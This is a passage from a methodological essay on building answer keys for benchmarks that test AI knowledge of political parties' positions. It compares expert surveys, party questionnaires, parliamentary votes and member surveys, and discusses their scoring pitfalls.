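Marks and Steenbergen (2007) give the most convincing reply in *Evaluating Expert Judgements*, where they apply methods from psychometrics, the theory behind psychological testing, to their own survey on European integration. If Budge's worry were justified, experts would have different parties or different years in mind, and the standard deviations of their answers would be large. Hooghe and colleagues find that they are quite small in the 2002 and 2006 waves, which is good evidence that most experts are answering roughly the same question. But it can't show which question that is. And a standard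 deviation of 3.3 on a 20-point scale, as in Benoit and Laver's survey, is large enough to allow a good deal of confusion.

Expert ratings barely move from one survey to the next, as McDonald and colleagues complained, but they do show change over decades. On the seven-point scale, average support for European integration among parties in twelve countries, weighted by their votes, rose from 5.4 in 1984 to 5.8 in 1992 and then fell to 5.2 in 2006. Green parties went from mild opposition to mild support. Another risk is hindsight. Experts answered the 2019 survey between February and May 2020, so a party that changed course that winter may have a 2019 score that partly reflects its position in 2020.

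None of this answers Budge's objection about words and deeds. The survey lets experts combine what a party says with what it does, and its defenders consider that a strength. Whether it is one depends on how the score is used. Someone who wants to test whether governments keep their promises can't use a score that already includes their behaviour, because a broken promise will have changed it. A voter who asks an AI what a party is like may want an answer that covers both. But if the question is what the party has promised, an AI that answers correctly could lose marks because the experts don't believe the promise.

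### Experts' leanings and gaps in their knowledge

*Three sides of the same coin* (Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues, 2023) cites Luigi Curini's 2010 work on projection bias, which means that experts' own political preferences can affect where they place parties. For example, a left-wing expert who dislikes a conservative party may put it further to the right than it is.

Benoit and Laver looked for this effect in their own data, which covered 387 parties in 47 countries. According to Hooghe and colleagues, unsympathetic experts gave significantly more extreme left-right scores than neutral or sympathetic ones for only seven parties. That is reassuringly few, since 387 tests at the usual 5% threshold would normally produce more by chance. But all seven were populist right or conservative-national parties, which doesn't look like chance. The test is also weakest for the parties that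 experts dislike most. If nearly every expert on a country dislikes a party, there are few neutral or sympathetic experts to compare them with, and any exaggeration they share affects the average score.

Hooghe and colleagues doubt that the profession is collectively wrong. They found that few experts took part in both the Chapel Hill survey and a rival one, yet the two surveys' results are similar. A few individuals therefore can't be driving both sets of scores, but experts who read the same newspapers and journals could still share a common impression.

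A more ordinary problem is that experts may not know a party's views. Small parties get less press coverage and academic attention, and new ones have no record for experts to draw on. Half of the experts gave no answer on the immigration policy of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. Letting them skip the question was sensible, since guesses would have made the score less accurate. But the published mean then depends on half the panel, and a tester can't tell this from the mean alone.

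Bakker and colleagues warn that only two experts completed the 2019 survey for Luxembourg and two for Cyprus. The dataset still includes fifteen parties from these countries, alongside parties scored by far more experts. In 2024 the team left Luxembourg out because too few experts had replied. Testers using the 2019 scores should probably leave out both countries.

### Mean or median

A Chapel Hill score is a mean, and Lindstädt and colleagues think the median would be better, mainly because the scale is bounded. If a party belongs at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, an expert can place it at most one point too far right but up to nine points too far left. Errors about extreme parties therefore pull the mean towards the centre. Experts who know little about a party add to this bias if they choose a number near the middle to be safe.

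The first row of this invented example shows the effect with four well-informed experts and one who is badly wrong. In the other two rows, the panel has split into two camps.

| Experts' answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 3, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 8, 9, 9 | 5 | 3 |

In the first row, one poor answer moves the mean a full point towards the centre but leaves the median at 9.

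Lindstädt and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating surveys in which they knew the parties' true positions. In each of 1,000 simulations, they gave 100 imaginary parties random positions from 0 to 10 and had between 5 and 20 imaginary experts rate them, each with some noise and a personal way of reading the scale. The mean rating was biased however many experts they added, while the median recovered the true positions almost perfectly, even with few experts.

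Expert judgement is harder to use as the correct answer when the experts disagree. When experts in the Chapel Hill survey rated the economic policy of the French Front National, they used almost the entire scale, with most answers around 2 to 3 or 8 to 10. The party's mean rating was centre-right, close to that of Poland's Civic Platform, whose experts largely agreed with one another. Hardly any expert had rated the Front National near its mean. Lindstädt and colleagues suggest that a far-right party that favours state intervention and subsidies can look right-wing to most experts and left-wing to others, and that neither group is wrong.

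They also simulated this case, by having some experts see certain extreme parties in mirror image, and the median again did better than the mean. But they had defined the majority's reading as the truth, which favours the median. When experts are really split, one answer can move the median a long way. In the last two rows of the table, changing one expert's answer from 9 to 2 lowers the mean by one point and the median by five. With a panel like that, it would be better to drop the item or accept either answer than to mark an AI against any single number.

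For most parties the choice of average makes little difference. Hooghe and colleagues found that averages giving less weight to outlying answers correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the ordinary means. But neighbouring parties can still change places. Lindstädt and colleagues found that replacing the mean with the median or the most common answer changed the order of at least one pair of parties in 20% to 50% of countries, depending on the wave and the scale. An AI asked which of two parties is further to the left could therefore be right under one average and wrong under another. Since the Chapel Hill team publishes the individual answers, a tester can calculate both averages and exclude the pairs whose order changes.

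### When readers know the party's name

Experts always know which party they are judging. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested how much a party's name affects how people read its statements. They gave ten coders 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos, with party labels attached at random. The coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

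Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) write in *LLMs as annotators* that the statements came from Austrian manifestos published between 1986 and 2013. One promised a modern and objective immigration policy. Each coder saw it either randomly attributed to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the conservative People's Party or the radical right Freedom Party, or with no party named.

The Green label multiplied the odds of a more favourable reading by about 2.6, and the Freedom Party label roughly halved them. The labels of the two mainstream parties had no measurable effect. (According to the paper's abstract, the radical right label made anti-immigration codes less likely, but the coefficients that Vallejo Vera and Driggers reprint indicate the opposite.) Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer found signs that coders relied on the label mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

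There is a case for taking the party label into account, even though doing so can look like plain bias. A "modern and objective" immigration policy probably does mean something different to the Greens than to the Freedom Party, and a reader who considers that may understand the sentence better. Defenders of expert judgement would say that experts are useful because they apply this kind of knowledge. But readers who relied on a party's name would be slow to notice if it departed from its reputation, for example if the Freedom Party softened its immigration policy. The experiment also counts against manifesto coding, because coders who know whose manifesto they are reading bring their own view of the party to a text they are supposed to judge by its words alone.

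Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, all now several generations old. The labels affected the models' readings too. The Green label made a positive reading 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the Freedom Party label made a negative one 17.2 points more likely. Unlike the human coders, the models also responded to the labels of the mainstream parties, and telling them to ignore party names did not remove the effect.

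An AI and the experts whose ratings form the answer key may both place a party by its reputation. The AI could then score well even where that reputation is out of date. A tester can look for this by choosing parties that have recently changed their policy and checking the AI's answers about them against documents with known dates.

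## The view that the group's official answers and votes are correct

Asking a party for its position is simpler than inferring it from other evidence, as manifesto coders and surveyed experts do. For example, a tester can ask the party to answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" to the statement that air travel should be taxed more, then give the AI the same statement and options. Nobody has to classify a manifesto paragraph or decide what a score of 6 on an environmental scale implies about taxing flights.

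Defenders of this answer key also argue that a party has the authority to decide its own policy, so a formal answer from its executive settles what the policy is. Outsiders have no standing to replace that answer with their own, even if they suspect it is insincere or know that most members dislike it. Defenders extend the argument to votes in parliament, which are actions as well as statements. A party that voted down a tax on flights took a side in public when its choice had consequences.

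Official answers also exist for parties that experts barely know. In 2009, the Wahl-O-Mat opened to every party on the ballot, according to its publisher, the German Federal Agency for Civic Education. Since that year, parties have also been able to add a short explanation of each answer. Trade unions and churches rarely fill in such questionnaires, so the nearest equivalent for them is a resolution passed by a congress or synod.

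### Three ways to get a party's answer

The Wahl-O-Mat relies on self-placement, meaning the parties answer for themselves. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, a group of 10 to 25 young people drafts around 100 statements from the parties' election programmes, and about 80 go to the parties. Each party's executive authorises its answers. The organisers then use a statistical procedure to drop statements that don't separate the parties well enough, and publish 38. 3pc's *In use millions of times*, an account by the website's design agency, adds that political scientists check the answers and ask a party to revise any that look inconsistent.

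The Wahl-O-Mat leaves out statements on which the parties agree, which makes it more useful to voters. This also makes an AI test based on it harder, because a model can't gain easy points by giving every party the consensus answer. But the test can't measure whether the model knows what the parties agree on.

The Dutch voting advice application Kieskompas introduced a second method in 2006, in which experts challenge the party's answer. The pan-European application euandi also uses it, and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe the steps. Each party receives a list of statements and an invitation to record its position on each, using a five-point scale and providing supporting documents. A team of country experts separately judges the party's position. Where the two differ, the experts ask the party for more evidence and try to reach agreement. If the party never replies, or the disagreement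 persists, the experts decide alone.

Many parties never reply. The table shows how many took part before each of three European Parliament elections.

| Election | All parties | Western Europe | Central and Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 39.5% of 260 | 49.9% of 175 | 23.4% of 85 |
| 2014 | 55.0% of 242 | 61.3% of 154 | 46.1% of 88 |
| 2019 | 54.3% of 274 | 60.4% of 175 | 44.4% of 99 |

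Even in 2019, experts alone placed about 125 of the 274 parties. Describing the euandi data as "the parties' own answers" would therefore be wrong for nearly half of them, and more often in the east than in the west.

Expert-only coding, the fallback in euandi, differs from an expert survey because the coders must find a text that supports each position. They can draw on manifestos, other party documents, interviews, press releases and the actions of representatives in office, and users can look up the quotation behind each placement. If the coders find no source for a position, they enter "no opinion". The method is more transparent than a Chapel Hill average, but the argument from authority no longer applies, because the party has not answered anything.

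Of the three methods, only self-placement fully meets the standard set by defenders of official answers. The Kieskompas method is a compromise for people who think parties sometimes adjust their answers to please voters. It probably produces better data when a party cooperates, because someone has checked the party's answer against the record, but the result is a negotiated position rather than an official one.

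### Problems with the statements and the coding

Kostas Gemenis, the political scientist who found that speeches had been used in place of manifestos, has also criticised voting advice applications, drawing mainly on the 2009 edition of euandi, then called EU Profiler. Several of his objections apply equally to an AI test that uses these applications' statements.

Some statements combine two claims. One proposed encouraging skilled immigration as a means of fostering economic growth. A party might welcome skilled workers for other reasons, or want growth by other means, and its single answer won't show which claim it was responding to. Other statements include a comparison, such as that criminals should be punished more severely. A party that disagrees may want lighter sentences or may be content with the present ones. An AI that describes the party as wanting lighter sentences could be badly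 wrong and still get full marks for "disagree".

"Neutral" is ambiguous too. It may mean a considered middle position, no position, or reluctance to admit an unpopular one. EU Profiler made this worse by counting missing answers as neutral when it combined answers into scales.

Gemenis also doubts that experts code party texts consistently. Teams that settle differences by discussion may defer to their senior members. In an exercise at the University of Twente, 80 students used party manifestos to place Dutch and German parties on 16 of the statements. By the standard measure of agreement in content analysis, their coding was unreliable on every statement. A second measure, better suited to rating scales, gave more mixed results. Students agreed much more on a specific question, whether Turkey should join the European Union, than on a vague one, whether the European Parliament should have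 more powers. This suggests that a tester should prefer specific statements. The exercise doesn't measure the error in EU Profiler itself, because the students were not country experts and had only manifestos to work from.

### Half a point for "neutral"

The marking rule that gives half credit for a near miss comes from the Wahl-O-Mat, which uses it to match voters with parties. bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), the official description of the calculation, gives 2 points for a match, 1 for an answer one step away and 0 for an opposite answer. Users can give a statement double weight or skip it, and skipped statements don't count. In bpb's worked example, the user skips two of the 38 statements and doubles seven, so the maximum is 29 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 86 points. The closest party gets 54 points, or 62.8% of the maximum.

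Researchers usually halve the points to 1, 0.5 and 0 and leave out the weights. The rule is sensible for voters, since someone with no view on a subject is closer to a party than someone who opposes the party's position. But it has an awkward property when used to mark an AI, which the official answers collected by Dalerci and colleagues illustrate. Of these, 47.5% are "agree", 39.7% "disagree" and 12.8% "neutral". A model that always gave the same reply would score as follows.

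| Reply to every question | Half-point rule | Exact match only |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree" | 53.9% | 47.5% |
| "Disagree" | 46.1% | 39.7% |
| "Neutral" | 56.4% | 12.8% |

Under the half-point rule, the best fixed reply is "neutral", which conveys nothing. It is never more than half wrong, so an AI that always gives it scores at least 50% for any party.

This becomes a serious problem when testers count refusals as neutral. An earlier version of *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) recorded "neutral" when a model replied that it wasn't designed to have personal opinions. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses the other 60. If refusals count as neutral, and the refused questions have the usual mix of answers, the model scores about 74%. It scores 40% if refusals count as errors and 100% if they are dropped. The Wahl-O-Mat's own rule would drop them,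 because a refusal is more like skipping a statement than answering "neutral". The clearest solution is to report both the share of questions the model answered and its accuracy on those.

Giving half a point for a near miss can hide how rarely a model takes a position. In the later version of the work, *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) asked six models for their own views on the statements and measured how closely these matched each party's answers. Claude 2.1 matched the Left party at 55.5% and the right-wing AfD at 51.2%, which makes it look like a moderate that partly agrees with both. On exact matches alone, the figures were 9.3% and 4.2%. The difference implies that Claude 2.1 was one step away from the Left on about 90% of the statements and took the opposite side on fewer than 1%, so it had hardly taken a position on anything. GPT-4o's match with the Left fell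 much less without the half points, from 71.7% to 56.3%.

### How well models know the official answers

Those figures concern the models' own leanings. Batzner and colleagues also tested the models' knowledge by asking whether a named party answers a statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and counted only exact matches as correct. The 418 statements came from one federal and ten state elections. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the six models and Cohere's Command the least. Accuracy was particularly low for the two big centrist parties, the Social Democrats and the conservative CDU/CSU.

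This is probably because reputation is a better guide to parties at the edges of the political spectrum. A model that knows only that the AfD is hostile to immigration and climate policy can guess many of its answers. Guessing from reputation works less well for a party that wants both more police and more social housing. The prompt may also have lowered the models' scores. The version printed in the paper names the party and the statement but not the state or the year, and Social Democrats in Berlin may well answer differently from those in Saxony-Anhalt. The models were already getting old when Batzner and colleagues ran the tests in January 2025, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

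Dalerci, Michael and colleagues avoided the problem of dates by naming the election year, and they tested far more parties. *MÖVE* (2026), the full account of their public-sector benchmark, reports results for 39 models. DeepSeek R1 and the much smaller GPT-4o Mini shared first place with 67.1% correct, followed by GPT-OSS 120B with 66.7% and Llama 3.3 70B with 66.3%. With 4,788 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 1.3 points, so these four are practically level. Small European models did worst as a group, with a median of 31.2%, slightly below the 33.3% expected from random guessing among three options.

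A best score of 67% is better than the 47.5% for always answering "agree", but it would be a poor result for a voter information service. It is less alarming than it looks because none of the top ten models was among the strongest available by the time the results appeared, and because most of the 64 parties are tiny. The six parties that Batzner and colleagues studied account for at most 912 of the 4,788 answers (38 statements per party in each of four elections), or about 19%. The overall score mainly reflects how accurately models can report, or guess, the views of parties that few voters ask about.

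Peters and colleagues provide some evidence of how well newer models recall larger parties' positions, although their study was designed to measure something else. In May and June 2026, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash using the official answers of seven German and eight Dutch parties from the 2025 elections. When the researchers removed the passage explaining a German party's position, Claude and Qwen usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Of these answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's official position. Comparing these figures with 67% somewhat favors Claude and Qwen, since a model may be more likely to answer when it can recall the party's positions well.

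### When the evidence is supplied

Peters and colleagues give credit only for handling the supplied evidence well, not for accurate recall. Three smaller AI models judge each answer with yes-or-no questions, grouped under faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality, and whether the tested model's confidence suits the evidence. The average of the three is the score for one condition. The overall score is a geometric mean across conditions, so one weak result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary mean. On the German data, Claude scored 91.8% overall, GPT 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%.

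| Evidence the model received | Average score, German parties |
|---|---|
| Clear passage on the party's position | 97% |
| No relevant passage | 86% |
| Passage rewritten to be vague | 85% |
| Two passages that contradict each other | 80% |

Burying the passage among similar ones or replacing it with an ideologically distant party's position barely changed the score. After the replacement, a model that faithfully reported the passage scored well for attributing to a party a view it doesn't hold. This answer key is unusual because it counts whatever the supplied passage supports as correct and uses the official answers mostly as material for the passages. That is a reasonable standard for a chatbot that searches documents before it replies, as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of accuracy about parties' real positions.

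When the passage was missing, GPT declined to answer every time and scored 100%, while Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%. All the models failed more often when the passage was vague. They told the user that the evidence was unclear in only 61% of answers, and in about a quarter they added claims that the passage didn't support. In the German test, when two passages conflicted, GPT and Qwen often committed to the first, which tended to be the party's real position. A simple accuracy test would have rewarded that choice, but Peters and colleagues mark it down because the user never learns of the conflict.

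Peters and colleagues' finding that models soften party rhetoric needs more caution. An AI had first rewritten the parties' explanations into a standard form, which the researchers acknowledge made them longer and more intense. A model that toned a passage down may therefore have ended up closer to the party's original wording. The judges' verdicts also matched less often on softening than on other aspects of impartiality, and no human checked them.

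### Chatbots as voting advisers

The Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots' advice on which party to vote for with that of two voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its press release *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), issued shortly before the parliamentary election of 29 October, reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the share was over 80%. *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) gives about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. It also reports the authority's explanation that the chatbots directed voters who leaned towards any party on the right or left to whichever of these two was on the same side.

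The chatbots could have known every official answer and still given bad advice, if they reduced the voter to "left" or "right" and then named the best-known party on that side, so the test doesn't show that they had the parties' positions wrong. Giving advice can also go wrong in more ways than reporting a position, because it depends on a matching rule and on how much weight the voter gives each issue. But the main finding doesn't depend much on the details of the answer key. Using the parties' own answers instead of expert-checked ones might change the best match for a particular voter, but neither set would match voters with very different views to the same two parties.

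Few Dutch people planned to ask AI for voting advice. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 were likely to do so, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those 55 and over.

### Votes as an answer key

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the case for using parliamentary votes instead of a questionnaire, which covers a few dozen statements that somebody chose. Parties can't decline to appear in the voting record. The paper argues that collecting every motion over a period avoids selection by experts, and that thousands of differently worded motions make the result less dependent on the phrasing of any one.

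They built three collections:

| Country | Motions | Period | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

The researchers kept only the part of each motion that proposes action, since the preamble often contains persuasive language. They coded a vote in favour as 1, a vote against as −1 and, in Spain, an abstention as 0. They then told models to vote for or against each motion and compared the results with the parties' votes. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. Naming a party as the motion's author also changed some of the models' votes. GPT-4o Mini, for instance, became less supportive when a motion was attributed to a right-wing party.

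A model with no views that always voted "for" would agree with each party exactly as often as that party votes in favour. Opposition parties usually have more reason than governing ones to support motions that call on the government to act. If the opposition is mainly on the left during the period, a model that simply tends to approve of proposals will look left-wing. Chen and colleagues found the same left-wing leaning in three countries and with different prompt wordings, but neither result rules out this tendency. Most of the models they tested were also small or old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

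The collections measure the models' own leanings, but a tester could also ask an AI how a party voted on a motion and mark the reply against the record. The record needs some interpretation first. In Spain, Chen and colleagues reduced more than 270,000 individual votes to the majority position in each party, which hides any votes against the party line. The Dutch parties GroenLinks and PvdA merged during the period, and where their votes had differed, the merged party received a 0, a middle position that neither had taken. The NSC, a new party, was given the votes that its leader, Pieter Omtzigt, had cast before it existed. These practical choices probably affect few motions, but an AI could lose marks for failing to reproduce a position that the researchers had constructed.

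### When a vote does not show a position

The most obvious difficulty is that coalition agreements can make a party vote against its own programme. Suppose a labour party has promised a wealth tax and then governs with a liberal party that rejects it. Their agreement rules out new taxes and commits both parties to vote together, so when an opposition party proposes a wealth tax, the labour party votes against it. If an AI says the labour party favours a wealth tax, its answer matches the party's programme, and very likely its members' views, but is wrong according to the vote. The vote is still the better guide for someone who wants to know whether the tax will pass under this government.

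Party discipline is less of a problem for using votes as the correct answer when the question is about the party's position. When legislators vote as their leaders instruct, their votes clearly record the leadership's position. But a unanimous vote may follow a bitter private argument, so the votes reveal little about what the legislators themselves think, and even less about what party members think.

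Opposition parties also vote tactically. They may reject a bill they mostly like to deny the government a success, or back a motion they could never afford to carry out because they know it will fail. A vote against a bill also doesn't show how the party wanted to change it. A socialist and a free-market liberal may both vote against a modest rise in the minimum wage for opposite reasons, but a record that codes votes as 1 or −1 gives them the same score. Basic Thinking (2025), a German online magazine, describes a voting advice tool that addresses this problem. The Real-O-Mat compares users' answers to 20 questions with how parties voted in the Bundestag, and users who disagree with a proposal can choose between "that goes too far" and "that doesn't go far enough".

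Bills also bundle many measures, so a party may accept a clause it dislikes to secure the rest. Parties without seats have no votes to examine, but the Wahl-O-Mat has answers from dozens of them.

A tester can reduce these problems and still use votes. Chen and colleagues recorded which parties submitted each Dutch and Norwegian motion. A party's own proposal is better evidence of what it wants than its vote on another party's proposal. Some motions are tactical too, but the party at least chose the wording. For votes on other parties' proposals, a party's speech or written statement explaining its vote often gives the reason. The tester can also check whether the party was in government at the time. If its votes on a subject reversed when it joined a coalition, the tester should either record both positions with their dates in the answer key or ask only how the party voted.

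### Speeches, press releases and leaders' remarks

Questionnaires appear before elections and votes follow the parliamentary timetable, but politicians comment on events every day. If a war or a banking crisis begins two years after the last election, public statements may be the only evidence of where a party stands. Some voting advice applications rely heavily on such statements. According to its *Methodenbericht Wahl Navi*, Vox Pop Labs bases the party positions in its German application on an extensive review of politicians' public statements and also contacts each party directly.

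A large party produces thousands of statements a year, so a determined researcher could find one to support almost any position. A finance minister, a backbencher and the head of the youth wing all speak as members of the party, but only some of them can commit it to a policy. Leaders may also change their emphasis to suit the audience, stressing tax cuts to business owners and hospitals to nurses, without contradicting the party's programme in either speech. A press release in the party's name is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview because someone had to approve it.

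Sometimes a statement really does contradict the programme. Suppose a party's programme promises to close the country's nuclear power stations, and a year later its leader calls for keeping them open. Neither source is automatically correct. If the leader announced a change of policy and the party's executive or parliamentary group backed it, the party's position has changed. The programme is then still the correct answer to what the party promised at the election, but not to what it supports now. If colleagues disowned the remark or the leader withdrew it, the programme still gives the party's current position.

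A conflict between the party leader and a conference resolution often stays unresolved for months. During that time the party has no settled position for an AI to report, and an accurate description will lose marks if the answer key allows only "agree" or "disagree". The tester should either leave the item out or give full marks only to an answer that describes the conflict, including who holds each view and when they expressed it.

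## The view that the members decide, by survey or by recognition

Party executives answer questionnaires and small committees write manifestos, but most members of a party do neither. On a rival view, a group is the people in it, and only they can say what it thinks. An executive speaks for a party because the members let it, so its answer is at best a report of their views and may be wrong.

The case for letting members decide is strongest for groups that have no executive. Vegans, deaf people and people in their twenties have never adopted a programme, and no conference could adopt one in their name. Charities and campaigners sometimes claim to speak for these people, many of whom never joined those organisations. Even where a party is involved, the question may be about its voters. If someone asks an AI what Green voters think of nuclear power, the answer won't be in the party's manifesto.

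A tester can either survey the members or ask whether they accept the AI's account of their views.

### Reaching the members

The best sample starts from the party's membership list, because every member then has a known chance of selection. Researchers need the party's cooperation for this, and a party that expects embarrassing results can refuse. Patrick Seyd and Paul Whiteley had the party's help when they surveyed British Labour members by post around 1990. The usual alternative is an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up with a polling company to answer surveys for small rewards. The company asks them whether they belong to a party and invites those who say yes. Tim Bale, Paul Webb and Monica Poletti studied British party members this way. Researchers can use a panel without the party's permission, but people who volunteer for surveys are probably keener on politics than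 members who pay their subscription and never attend a meeting.

Low response rates can distort a survey more than small samples do. Suppose a researcher writes to 2,000 members about a tax on flights, and 600 reply, 60% of them in favour. The margin of error for 600 replies is about four points, so a majority of members seems to favour the tax. But if only 45% of the 1,400 who didn't reply favour it, support among all 2,000 is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 45 = 49.5%. Writing to ten times as many people would shrink the margin of error without correcting the 10.5-point error. Researchers can give extra weight to replies from the kinds of member who rarely answered, such as the young, but that helps only if the young members who replied think like the ones who didn't.

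Party members are also scarce, making up only a few percent of adults in most democracies. A national survey therefore includes hardly any, and researchers often study supporters instead, meaning people who vote for a party or identify with it. Supporters are usually less committed than members and follow politics less closely, so a survey of supporters can't replace a survey of members.

Surveys usually include few supporters of a small party. Toshkov and Romeijn (2021), in *How to estimate the policy preferences of party supporters*, give the example of a party with 5% support, which would have about 50 supporters in a survey of 1,000 people. If those 50 are evenly split on a policy, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 62%, nearly 12 points either side of the estimate. Toshkov and Romeijn call the interval 12 points wide, which appears to be half its width. Some published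 estimates for small parties are based on a dozen people.

### Supporters who use voting advice websites

Toshkov and Romeijn sought larger samples from users of voting advice applications. One of these websites collected answers from more than 650,000 people before the Dutch election of 2012, and another from more than 66,000 before the German election of 2013. Of these, 45,659 Dutch and 12,737 German users gave usable details of how they had voted, and Toshkov and Romeijn counted them as supporters of the party they had chosen at the previous election. They matched five questions from each website with similar ones from national surveys.

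The users are not a random sample of the electorate. They tend to be younger, better educated and more interested in politics, and more of them are male. To find out how much this matters, Toshkov and Romeijn compared them with survey estimates that they had improved using multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). In MRP, a statistical model uses all the respondents to predict how each type of person, such as women in their thirties with a degree, will answer. The researchers then weight each prediction by how common that type is among the party's supporters. Toshkov and Romeijn used ten age bands, four levels of education and two genders, which gave 80 types.

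| Website users compared with modelled surveys | Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 5 | 10 |
| Correlation, unweighted users | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Correlation, users weighted to match supporters | No data for weighting | 0.86 |
| Average gap by issue, unweighted users | 6–11 points | 12–25 points |

The correlations look better than the gaps because a correlation ignores any shift that affects all the parties equally. On tougher punishment for criminals, the Dutch correlation was 0.90, so the two methods largely agreed on which parties' supporters favoured it more, but their estimates for a given party differed by 25 points on average. Something other than the website's users may explain this gap, since the two questions were worded differently and Toshkov and Romeijn suspect that the modelling pulled the parties too close to the national average.

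Data like these can test whether an AI knows which party's supporters are more in favour of nuclear power, but they are too rough to justify marking it down for answering 60% instead of 50%.

The result also depends on how the researcher counts people who have no view. Suppose 45 of 100 supporters agree with a policy, 35 disagree and 20 are neutral or don't know. Support is 56% among those with an opinion and 45% among all 100, so the same replies can produce a majority or a minority. Toshkov and Romeijn calculated everything both ways. Including people without a view reduced the average gap between the two sources from 9 points to 4 on a German speed limit, but increased it from 11 to 16 on Turkey's accession to the European Union.

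They chose not to check their estimates against the parties' official positions, because a party and its voters may disagree. Defenders of official answers would presumably ask why the voters' opinions should count as the party's.

### Whether the answers are stable

Even a perfect sample can give poor evidence of what people think. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no opinion on the issues pollsters raise and pick an answer more or less at random. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides between interviews, and on one question their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been slowly changing their minds, more answers should have changed over four years than over two. Converse inferred that a minority held firm views and the rest were in effect answering at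 random.

Members who answer at random can be hard to detect in survey results. In the invented party where 62% of members favour a tax on flights, perhaps only 40% have a firm view, split four to one in favour, while the other 60% answer at random. The survey result would still be 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions were at fault, because someone with a steady view may answer a vague question differently on different days. Once Achen allowed for this kind of error, the opinions looked very stable. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder added in 2008 that instability is much lower when researchers average a person's answers to several questions on one subject.

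Both explanations probably hold for some people and some issues. Either way, a single "agree or disagree" question is a weak basis for an answer key. Someone building a key from a survey of members should ask several questions about each subject and offer "don't know" as an answer.

### Marking an AI against a 55–45 split

A survey measures what share of members hold each view, while most AI tests require one correct answer. The tester can mark the AI on whether it picks the majority view or on how close it comes to the surveyed shares. Suppose 55% of members agree with a statement and the rest disagree, and an AI simulates a thousand members. Majority marking gives the AI 1 if most of its simulated members agree and 0 if most disagree. Share marking gives it 1 minus the gap between the simulated and the real share who agree.

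| Simulated members who agree | Majority mark | Share mark |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.55 |
| 56% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 48% | 0 | 0.93 |

Majority marking gives full marks to an AI that wrongly says the party is unanimous and none to one whose estimate is seven points off. Share marking more sensibly ranks the second AI higher, but it can also give high marks to an AI that knows nothing. An AI that always answers 50–50 would score 0.95 here, and 0.70 if members were split 80–20. A good share mark therefore means little until the tester compares it with what the 50–50 answer would have scored on the same questions.

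Small samples also distort majority marking more than share marking. If the true split is 55–45 and the survey reaches 50 people, about one survey in five will show a majority on the wrong side. An AI that gives exactly the right shares then scores zero. Under share marking, the same AI would lose five to six points on average.

If an AI has to report the members' position in words and only a slim majority agrees, "narrowly in favour" is a better answer than "agree". A tester could accept "divided" as correct when the survey doesn't show which side is larger.

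The best-known AI test that uses survey shares as the answer key is OpinionQA, which Shibani Santurkar and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. For each question, the researchers compared a model's probabilities for the options with the shares of people who chose them, in the country as a whole and in 60 demographic groups. Their measure accounts for the distance between options, so moving 10% of the answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" counts as a larger difference than moving them to "agree". The models of the time matched people poorly, even when told to answer as a member of a particular group. One model that its developer had tuned with human feedback often put nearly all its probability on a single option, like the AI in the table that made every member agree.

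Training can reduce this problem. In 2025, Joseph Suh and colleagues trained models on the share of each American subgroup that chose each answer to 3,362 survey questions. The gap between the models' shares and people's shrank by up to 46% compared with earlier methods, and the models also improved on surveys not in the training data.

### Members' voices and outsiders' imitations

The share of people who choose each multiple-choice answer doesn't show how they explain themselves, and a model may have learned its explanations from people outside the group. Writers online seldom mention their own race or eyesight, and when a text refers to blind people, the writer is quite likely to be sighted. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) reasoned that a model told to speak as a blind person would therefore sound like a sighted person's idea of one (*Large language models that replace human participants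 can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*).

The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender combined, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers also told four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two much smaller open models) to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers each time.

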